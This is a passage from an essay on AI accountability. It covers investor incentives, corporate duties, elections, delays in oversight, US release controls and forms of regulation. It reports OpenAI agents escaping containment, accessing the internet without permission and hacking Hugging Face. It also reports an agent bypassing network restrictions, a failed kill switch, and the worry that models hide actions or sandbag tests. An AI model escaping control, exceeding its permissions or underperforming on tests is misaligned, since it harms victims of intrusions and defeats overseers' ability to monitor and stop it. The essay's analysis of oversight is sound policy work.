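The difference is largest for catastrophes, because shareholders, like a judgment-proof developer, can lose only what they have at stake. If a company worth $1.7 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value at the end of its first day of trading, had a 1 per cent chance of causing $5 trillion of harm, the expected loss would be $50 billion for society but at most $17 billion for the shareholders. A pension fund that owned shares in every large company would have more reason to worry, because a disaster on that scale would also reduce the value of its other holdings.

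The warnings did not deter buyers. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the most ever raised in an initial public offering (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares began trading on 19 November and closed just above $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

If AI killed everyone, nobody could collect on a bet against Anthropic, so even an investor who considered this likely would have no financial reason to make one. The share price mostly reflects futures in which shareholders are alive to be paid, so it doesn't show that investors have examined the danger of extinction and found it small. The price could fall after a scandal or a costly accident, but nobody can use it as a warning of the worst outcomes.

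Investors who want changes at Anthropic have little power to demand them. Mowshowitz explains that the founders hold a special class of shares that will let them largely run the company indefinitely. They and the employees can together overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to protect its public mission. The trust will run the company only once enough of the founders have left.

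This arrangement is bad for accountability to investors but may be good for safety. Anthropic announced its pause in the general release of new advanced models 11 days after its shares began trading. Shareholders who had just paid a record sum might well have voted against the pause, but the founders did not need their approval. But the pause covered releases rather than development, and Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow development unless the rest of the industry does too.

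### The companies' duties to the public

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Anthropic's purpose is "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), which suggested that this duty might lead some investors to value the shares less.

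The duty mainly protects directors. If they give up profit for safety, shareholders will find it hard to sue them. The public gets much less protection, because under Delaware law, which governs both companies, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. In a listed company, those suing must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Since Anthropic's listing, a campaign group could therefore gain the right to sue by buying about 21,000 shares. It would probably lose, because courts accept almost any balance that well-informed directors without a personal stake might sensibly have chosen.

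Delaware also requires a periodic statement on how the company has served the people it materially affects. Chakravorti finds that Anthropic's disclosures describe effort rather than results. The prospectus covers harm to investors, and Chakravorti proposes a "Public Risk Statement" to cover harm to everyone else. Chakravorti runs a register of such harms and would like companies to use it, but it is clear without the register that the prospectus leaves them out.

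OpenAI's duty has more force behind it because a nonprofit controls the company. The nonprofit's special shares let it choose almost the whole board, and it makes the final decisions on safety and security, according to *OpenAI IPO治理风险巨大 投资者警惕非营利控制* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN. The nonprofit must put its charitable mission ahead of the share price, but it owns 26 per cent of the company, so stopping a profitable model would cost it a lot of money. A coalition of more than 50 nonprofits has asked the US stock market regulator to make OpenAI fully disclose what this structure means for investors.

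The public has learned less from OpenAI's plans to sell shares than from Anthropic's. Wehner (2026) reports in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that OpenAI submitted a confidential draft prospectus in June without deciding when to list. A company need not publish such a draft until about two weeks before it starts marketing its shares, and Altman has since ruled out listing in 2026. He may be right that staying private leaves more room for safety work, but it also means OpenAI does not have to disclose what Anthropic had to.

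### From opinion to law

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 per cent of US adults, including majorities of both parties' supporters, said AI was developing too fast, and 8 per cent said too slowly. By early December, Congress had still passed no law on frontier AI, though members had proposed several.

Telling a pollster that AI is moving too fast takes little effort and doesn't commit anyone to a particular law. In an election, voters also have to choose one candidate to represent them on every issue. Someone who wants strict AI laws may still vote for a candidate who opposes them because of taxes or abortion. A member of Congress can therefore disagree with most constituents about AI and keep the seat, as long as few of them base their vote on it.

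Voters were much more effective when they could decide a single question themselves. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that on 3 November they voted on 41 local measures about data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, and favoured limits in 40. They approved five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. In Wilmington, Ohio, they rejected rezoning that would have let companies build data centres on four areas of residential land.

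Grove City, also in Ohio, now requires voter approval for any development that would cover more than 50 acres, draw more than 20 megawatts of power or need more than half a million gallons of water a day. This is a form of licensing in which the voters decide whether to grant the license. They can veto a project before construction, without waiting for harm to occur and then establishing who is responsible.

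The 40 results are less representative of the country than they look. More than half came from Ohio, and nine were non-binding. Places where nobody objects to data centres also have little reason to hold a vote. But such one-sided results are hard to dismiss when the industry had every chance to persuade people.

The voters were mostly acting on local concerns, not trying to prevent an AI catastrophe. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, land use and local control among those concerns, and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution. People can see these harms from their homes or on a utility bill. A company that one town turns away can build in another, and none of the measures restricts what a developer may train. If enough towns refused, computing power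 would become scarcer and AI might develop more slowly, but the scarcity would hold back safe and dangerous models alike.

### What AI money bought in the midterms

Developers and their investors also tried to influence who would sit in the legislatures that judge them. The political network Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. According to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million, while Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that it did not spend the money on elections.

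According to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026), AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, most of it before November. More than two-fifths of their spending on primaries went to one Democratic contest in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent nearly twice as much, about $15 million, supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future therefore helped defeat Bores, but did not get a winner who disagreed with him about safety.

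In South Carolina, two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. White (2026) counts AI and cryptocurrency money together in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* and finds that the side that money backed lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called.

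This is weaker evidence of a revolt against AI than it first appears. Democrats took control of Congress and gained a net 262 seats in state legislatures, and in such an election many Republicans would have lost no matter who paid for their advertisements. Anger about data centres may have contributed to the Democrats' victories, as *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argues, but its effect is hard to separate from that of everything else voters disliked.

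The defeats don't prove that the money had no influence. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes an effort to punish lawmakers who promote state AI rules. Such a threat works best on politicians who drop a bill to avoid being targeted as Bores was, and a count of lost races doesn't include them. Leading the Future also spent most of its general-election money on safe seats, where it was unlikely to change who won but may have earned some goodwill from people who will vote on AI laws. Altman, however, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

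### Correcting errors without forbidding things

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that societies mostly become safer by trying things and correcting their mistakes. An official who bans a new product may never learn that it was harmless, because nobody uses it. Officials are also blamed for disasters they allow but rarely for benefits they prevent, which makes them too cautious. A company that releases a bad product soon hears complaints from its customers, and a government that makes bad decisions can lose the next election.

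The GPT-4o episode supports this argument. OpenAI's own tests had not stopped the update, so an official reviewing it in advance might easily have approved it too, but the public found the fault within days. The midterms offer less support. Members of Congress elected in November will take office in January 2027 and will not be up for re-election until late 2028 at the earliest. Frontier developers will probably release several generations of models in that time, and voters will know little about any models the companies do not release.

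In the data-centre votes, voters mostly chose bans, which is a problem for anyone who would rely on elections in place of prohibitions. Some of those bans may be mistakes, if a town gives up tax revenue over a danger that was never serious. But voters can repeal a ban, and Maine's three moratoriums last only six months.

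## Delay and irreversible harm

Wildavsky's case for trial and error assumes that people can still correct a mistake once they notice it. Accountability rests on the same assumption. It works in six steps: something goes wrong (the event), someone notices (detection), someone works out what it means (recognition), outsiders learn of it (disclosure), a forum decides whether the developer behaved acceptably (judgement), and something changes (correction). This is a feedback loop, and delay can make a feedback loop useless, as it would for a thermostat that set the heating by yesterday's temperature.

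Rosenbacke and colleagues draw on control theory to argue that information has to arrive while someone can still use it to change the outcome. If it comes later, a regulator may keep its formal authority but lose practical control. Delays also add up, so a quick court ruling is little help if a developer needs two months to understand what its models are doing.

### The Hugging Face breach, stage by stage

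OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives dates for most of the stages in its agents' break-in.

| Stage | What happened | Date in 2026 | Days since the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Event** | An agent reached the internet without permission | 26 May | 0 |
| **Detection** | An OpenAI team saw forbidden internet access | Late May | Less than 7 |
| **Recognition** | OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach | 20 July | 55 |
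| **Disclosure** | OpenAI announced its part in the breach | 21 July | 56 |
| **Judgement** | METR and Redwood Research published their findings | 26 August | 92 |
| | A UN scientific panel published its brief | 21 September | 118 |
| **Correction** | OpenAI began stopping the tests, then tightened its safeguards | From 19 July | From 54 |

Almost all of the delay before disclosure came between detecting the forbidden access and understanding what it meant. The team that saw the access in May did not convey its significance to the people who later had to deal with it. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI's security staff opened an incident the next day, removed some exposed credentials, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume, without understanding that containment had failed. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet, and on 11 July they got into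 Hugging Face.

Rosenbacke and colleagues attribute recognition of the problem to the July audit, while OpenAI attributes it to an investigation that a security alert prompted on 19 July. Either way, OpenAI had 46 days between the first unauthorised access and the break-in, and in that time it fixed only a symptom of the problem.

Hugging Face, the victim, responded faster than OpenAI. It had stopped the attack, announced it on 16 July and contacted the FBI before either company knew where the attack came from, according to Advance's *My AI agent attacked your company*, which cites Reuters. Once OpenAI made the connection, it told the public within a day. A law that punished late disclosure would therefore have achieved very little here unless it also made OpenAI look harder in June.

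For the first outside review, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood, two AI safety research groups, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That scope excluded the signs in May and the failed repair. METR said explicitly that its review was not a comprehensive search for root causes, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*.

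The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 40 experts whom the General Assembly brought together to assess AI, looked more widely but has no power over OpenAI. The panel offered options from other industries instead of recommendations, and its *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is. The panel's main finding was that stopping this incident does not show that people will keep control of more capable agents. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), adds that agents may learn to hide what they do. If so, detection, the only early stage that went quickly this time, will slow down.

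Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel treated a failure of company oversight as a technical mystery and neglected ordinary corporate liability. OpenAI's account partly supports them. The company already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be generous, since OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying the incident, but the delay was plainly due in large part to choices that a court could call careless. Better management would not resolve the panel's worry about concealment, because managers cannot act on signs that nobody can see.

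OpenAI itself imposed the consequences that followed. It isolated the weights of the model mainly responsible and suspended risky work on its research computers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in August. The new monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as what it monitors. OpenAI accepted these substantial burdens without an order from anyone. However, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) cites experts who thought OpenAI's own policy might already have required it to pause work on the models. California's attorney general opened an investigation, but OpenAI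 had chosen its main corrections before any official ruled on its conduct.

### How far the models move in the meantime

A delay of two months matters more when models are improving quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, track the improvement for METR with a measure called the time horizon. This is the length of task, judged by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. On METR's tasks, which are largely about software, the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, a delay of t months would multiply it by

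2^(t/3.6)

In November 2026, the best public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours. That limit would grow to about 1.5 times its starting length in two months and 32 times in 18 months. Thirty-two times 27 hours is 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work.

The table below shows how long some of the processes already described took. The last column shows how much the time horizon would grow in that time at METR's rate.

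| Process | Time taken | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood's review, from OpenAI's disclosure to publication | 5 weeks | 1.3 times |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic, from promise to first findings | 8 weeks | 1.4 times |
| EU AI Act, from developers' first duties to the power to fine them | 12 months | 10 times |
| New York's RAISE Act, from first passage to taking effect | 18 months | 32 times |
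| Garcia's suit against Character.AI, from filing to dismissal | About 2 years | 100 times |

Audits can roughly keep up with the models, but legislation and lawsuits are too slow. And Garcia's case was fairly short for American litigation, because it ended without a trial.

The last column should be read with some care, because a model that can work 32 times as long is not 32 times as dangerous, and a trend this steep may not last. Lawsuits also change conduct before they end, as Garcia's did when Character.AI added safeguards soon after she sued. But the slow processes cannot supply a standard in time. Developers can learn rather little about agents that can work unattended for a day from a 2026 ruling on a 2024 chatbot.

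Slow rule-making counts against limits as well. The Next Web (2026) describes what the UN panel calls an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers want reliable evidence before they legislate, but by the time they have enough, the technology has often changed. If they wait for the evidence, they will set the limit too late, but if they act sooner, they may forbid the wrong thing. A limit has an advantage only once it exists, because it then applies to the next model without anyone having to discover harm first.

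### Publishing the time to build and the time to check

Nobody outside the companies can tell whether checking models is falling behind building them. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish the time to build and the time to check each new generation of model. The time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The time to check is how long an independent team with full access needs to complete a review whose contents it set in advance. The review would establish what the model can do, what people can no longer trust it with, and what remains unexplained.

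Suppose a developer builds a new generation every 4 months, each review takes 6 months, and one team reviews the generations in order. The team finishes reviewing the first generation 6 months after it is ready. It finishes the fifth review 14 months after the fifth generation is ready, and by then the developer has completed the eighth. A second team working in parallel would stop the backlog from growing. But each review would still take 6 months, so its findings would arrive after the next generation was ready.

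Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that the ratio between the time spent checking a model and the time spent building it does not measure safety. A review's length does not show how good it is, and there is no reason why checking a model should take less time than building it. They are more interested in "review debt", their term for serious questions about one generation that remain open when the developer starts the next. Each developer would therefore state in advance which checks it must complete before taking the next step.

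A developer could easily manipulate the figures, for example by starting the building clock late or by defining the review so narrowly that it avoids the hard questions. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want an outside supervisor to eventually keep both clocks. Until then, they would let developers publish their own numbers along with the definitions behind them. This would place little burden on developers and would reveal a growing backlog, but it would not make anyone wait for a review to finish.

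### Halts prepared in advance

Defenders of accountability can answer that delay depends on preparation. Stock exchanges decide in advance how far prices must fall before trading stops, so nobody has to decide during a panic. A developer can prepare a halt in the same way, and OpenAI's second incident shows how much time this can save.

On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got round its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (吴, 2026), a report from China's state broadcaster, the company's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and people were reviewing it 3 minutes later. They ended the training run after 2.5 hours. An earlier incident, in the summer, had taken 55 days just to recognize.

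OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* gives the dates of the pause as 20 September to 1 October. The company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar".

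The longest delay in the response came between the human review and the end of the run. In August, OpenAI had told its staff to pause an activity if they could not dismiss a top-level alert within 30 minutes. Perhaps this alert ranked lower, since OpenAI considered the incident less serious than the earlier ones. But TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch failed.

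OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system meant to prevent that. The system connects to every job in which a model produces output on the company's research computers, and can stop the output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system breaks down, the models stop too. This nearly removes the delay in carrying out a decision, but it doesn't shorten the time people take to decide, which would have been most of the delay in July even if the models could have been stopped instantly.

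The September response is good evidence that embarrassment can make a developer respond much faster. OpenAI had spent the summer explaining the first incident to the public, and it caught the second within minutes. But it decided for itself when to halt and when to resume. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a supervisor that could order both, but no outsider had that power over OpenAI. A halt that works because someone wrote the rule beforehand is also more like a limit than like judgement after the fact. OpenAI moved further towards limits on 28 September. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

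### Harm that nobody can undo

The Hugging Face breach was mostly recoverable. The company could replace stolen credentials and repair its servers, and it could in principle recover its costs from OpenAI. Accountability suits such harm because, even when it works slowly, it repairs some of the damage and makes a repeat less likely.

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot withdraw them if the model turns out to be dangerous, since anyone may have kept a copy. The same is true if the weights are stolen. Control Room can stop a model only on OpenAI's own computers. Loss of control could be worse. The UN panel defines it as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, so they would also have lost the means to correct the problem.

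Suppose a new model has a 95 per cent chance of being safe and bringing 10 units of benefit, and a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous, bringing no benefit and eventually causing 100 units of harm. A review would show whether the model is safe, but waiting for it would reduce the benefit of a safe model to 9 units. If the model is dangerous and the developer has kept it on its own servers, the developer notices the danger and withdraws the model after 10 units of harm.

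| | Model stays on the developer's servers | Developer publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Release now** | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| **Wait for the review** | 8.55 | 8.55 |

The model and the odds are the same in both columns, but releasing immediately is slightly better than waiting when the developer can withdraw the model and much worse when it cannot. This difference shrinks as withdrawal gets slower. If a dangerous model would do harm of more than 19 before the developer withdrew it, waiting would be better even for a model on the developer's own servers.

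This is why people who favour limits care so much about irreversibility. They can accept lawsuits and bad publicity as a sensible way to deal with faulty chatbots and still want someone to be able to refuse the few steps that cannot be undone. Rosenbacke and colleagues likewise think that control over any irreversible decision is meaningful only if someone can prevent the decision beforehand.

Accountability can still deter developers from causing irreversible harm, even though it comes too late to correct it. A developer that feared ruin might keep its model's weights private even if no rule required it. But deterrence would have to succeed the first time, with no earlier case from which anyone could learn what to fear, and it is weakest for harms larger than the developer could pay for.

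Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. If a review holds back a model that would have found a treatment, some patients who might have lived will die. The table counts such losses only as a reduction in benefits from 10 to 9. If a review caught only half of the dangerous models, someone who expected waiting to halve the benefits would prefer immediate release, even where the developer was publishing the weights.

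People also disagree about how close the irreversible dangers are. Paul Christiano, a US government technology adviser who sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to AInauten's *OpenAI laut Board-Mitglied nicht auf Kurs, Risiko eines Kontrollverlusts ausreichend zu senken*. He also thinks OpenAI is not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. His warning matters because the board has the final say on safety at OpenAI, but it is one person's judgement, and he gives no figure for the risk.

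## Limits on what may be built: forms, enforcement and failures

Preventing an irreversible step requires someone with the power to refuse it beforehand. In 2026 the US government took that power over frontier models without a new law from Congress. In an October Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. More than two months after officials finished the rules, the public still did not know which models they covered, who had read them, or whether they stopped companies from sharing models with other governments.

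### How the US came to control releases

In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding flaws in software, and officials began to worry about what hackers could do with it. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, was a mild first response. It told agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order disclaims any mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model.

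Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. They are the same model, but Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Anthropic offered Mythos only to selected partners for defensive security work. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. The government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

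The two sides disagree about what prompted the letter. Researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. They reportedly worked at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. David Sacks said that the workaround made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the fault or withdraw the model. An official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026).

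Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the researchers worked for Amazon but plays down what they found. Their technique led Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested other models. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the government had also seen the evidence and could have repeated the test.

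Commerce's legal basis for its letter was weak. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. Commerce used a tool that lets it notify a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it now needs a licence to export something. The rule it cited concerns military intelligence users from a short list of countries, but the letter covered all foreign nationals. Fable's users also never receive the model, because the weights stay on Anthropic's servers, and Commerce had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

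Commerce could reply that foreign developers copy a model's abilities by sending it huge numbers of questions and training their own models on the answers, a technique called distillation. Nobody had tested that argument in court. Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which probably left the judge little to decide.

On 26 June Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. It lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, and customers regained access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic had also promised officials expanded early access to future models and their safeguards.

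Nationality had little to do with this. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to keep foreign nationals out. Commerce apparently used a law about foreigners to obtain a safer product for everyone. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described his office's role as a licensing authority would, saying it had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable.

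On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, without needing a letter. It was formally free to refuse, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) reports that Sam Altman told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI said in its announcement that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. The administration cleared a general release on 8 July.

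People with very different politics described these events the same way. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, considered the Fable directive the preclearance that Trump's order had disclaimed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion on the day OpenAI limited GPT-5.6.

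### To whom the official answers

The administration completed the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline. Two days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the administration would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it. More than two dozen organisations of the left and right asked the administration to publish it, according to Semafor. The nonprofit Protect Democracy went to court on 1 September to enforce a Freedom of Information Act request, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*.

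On 30 October the government refused to release any of the records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) goes through the index of the withheld records, which total only 60 pages. The framework takes up seven of those pages. Another 28 records are mostly emails telling AI companies which partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. They date from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were still deciding who could use new models long after the dispute over Fable had ended.

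Some of this secrecy is reasonable. If the government published its hacking test, developers could train models to pass it, and spies could use a list of companies with early access to decide where to look. It is harder to see how publishing the steps of a review or the law that permits it would harm national security. The government cited only one record on legal authority, and it classed that record as privileged advice.

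Officials who block a model also need to be accountable to someone. The commerce secretary and the NSA director answer to the president, who can dismiss them. A developer has much less power over them. Trump's order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, and the export-control statute exempts most decisions under it from the usual judicial review of agency decisions. That leaves mainly constitutional claims and claims that Commerce exceeded its powers. Congress can hold hearings on these decisions, but voters cannot judge the ones they never hear about.

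The Center for American Progress gives two examples of how a president could abuse this. Officials could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic one, or hold back one company's model while clearing a model from a rival in which the president's family had invested. There is no evidence that either has happened, but outsiders would have little chance of finding out if it did. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over a Pentagon decision to label the company a supply-chain risk, so even a well-founded order against Anthropic would have looked like revenge.

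A limit therefore reduces one accountability problem but creates another, because the public now has to trust the person with the veto. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a defined process. Conner would also require disclosure, provide access to the courts and perhaps let Congress overrule the decision. Amodei had asked for something similar days before the letter arrived, arguing that the government should be able to block dangerous models but needed safeguards against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

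### How each form of limit works, and how developers can evade it

The June order is one way to write a limit. The main forms differ in what triggers them and how easily someone can get around them.

| Form | What triggers it | Who decides | How a breach comes to light | How to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prohibited use** | Selling or using a system for a banned purpose | National authorities and courts | Complaints and inspections | Describe the purpose differently |
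| **Computing threshold** | The number of operations used in training | Legislators set the number; the developer counts | Records of chips, cloud use and electricity | Train more efficiently, or copy a larger model |
| **Capability threshold** | Results of a test | Whoever runs the test | Repeat tests, or an incident | Test badly, or add abilities afterwards |
| **Licensing** | A plan to train or release a model | A licensing authority | Easily for a release, hardly at all for secret training | Use the model only internally, or move abroad |
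| **Moratorium** | Any work of the banned kind | Legislators, or the parties to a treaty | Inspectors, chip tracking and whistleblowers | Hidden data centres and smuggled chips |

Article 5 of the EU AI Act shows the strengths and weaknesses of prohibiting particular uses of AI. As adopted in 2024, it bans eight practices, including social scoring, manipulation that causes significant harm, and systems that infer employees' or students' emotions. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, more than double the maximum percentage for breaches of the duties on general-purpose models. Anyone may complain to a national authority, and people often know when an employer is monitoring them. But the act does not count pain or tiredness as emotions, and it allows emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons, so a company might sell much the same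 camera by calling it a fatigue detector. Article 5 also does not cover dangerous general-purpose models, because they have no single purpose to prohibit.

A computing threshold is easier to check, because a large training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Mintz (2026), a law firm, contrasts the thresholds in state laws with the classified tests in Trump's order. The trouble is that developers keep learning to do more with less computation. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that between 2012 and 2023 the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that trend continued, a model that takes C operations to train today would after t months take only

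C × 2^(−t/8)

At that rate, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 10²⁵ in about 27 months. A fixed cap would slow progress without stopping it, and each year more developers could match the most dangerous models of earlier years without exceeding the cap. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, rivalled OpenAI's GPT-4o. By the usual rule of thumb (six operations per active parameter for each fragment of training text), it took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a third of the EU's threshold. The European Commission can apply the stricter rules to a model below the threshold if it is capable enough, but officials then still need a test of capability.

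Capability thresholds come closer to what people worry about, but they are only as reliable as the test. A test can miss an ability that appears only once someone connects the model to better tools. A model that recognises a test may also perform worse on purpose. The NSA's classified test is harder to train for than a public one, but a developer cannot tell how close its next model is to the threshold unless officials disclose it.

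### Smuggled chips

Anyone who wants to limit training has to know where the chips are. The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the smuggling since then gives some idea of how much people evade a limit of this kind. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000.

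That would matter a great deal to a cap on training. If each of those 140,000 chips performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 achieves in practice, someone who gathered them all in one place could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in three weeks. But the chips are of different kinds and many buyers hold them, so a secret project would have far fewer. The controls also made chips scarcer and more expensive in China, and buyers would hardly have turned to smugglers if they could have got enough chips legally.

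Governments can weaken their own limits too. On 8 December 2025, US prosecutors announced they had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Its members had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fictitious company. The same day, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds.

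### The case for licensing

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and many co-authors, made an influential case for considering licensing when it was still hypothetical. The paper described three problems. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, even after release. Developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once people have it. And abilities spread quickly, because others can steal, copy or reproduce a model. The paper argued that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough. It proposed safety standards, reporting to regulators and powers of enforcement, which might include licences to develop or deploy the most capable models. It also warned that such measures could be excessive for the models that existed then.

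Much of this has held up. OpenAI's engineers did not expect their agents to break into Hugging Face, and Chinese developers have stayed close behind the leading American ones. But a licence required only for release would have come too late to prevent that breach.

Licensing also shifts the burden of proof to the developer, which has to show that its model is safe enough. In a lawsuit, the injured person generally has to prove that the developer did something wrong, so uncertainty favours the developer. Under licensing, uncertainty favours waiting, which is justified mainly when a release would be irreversible.

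### The case for a moratorium

A licensing authority needs to be able to tell a safe model from a dangerous one. Supporters of a moratorium think nobody can do this for superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon.

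The argument is stronger than its brevity suggests. If Evan Hubinger is right that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, an honest licensing authority would have to refuse every application to build it. A moratorium would achieve the same result without requiring officials to resist repeated pressure from companies. The signatories also put the burden of proof on the developers, who are proposing to take the risk.

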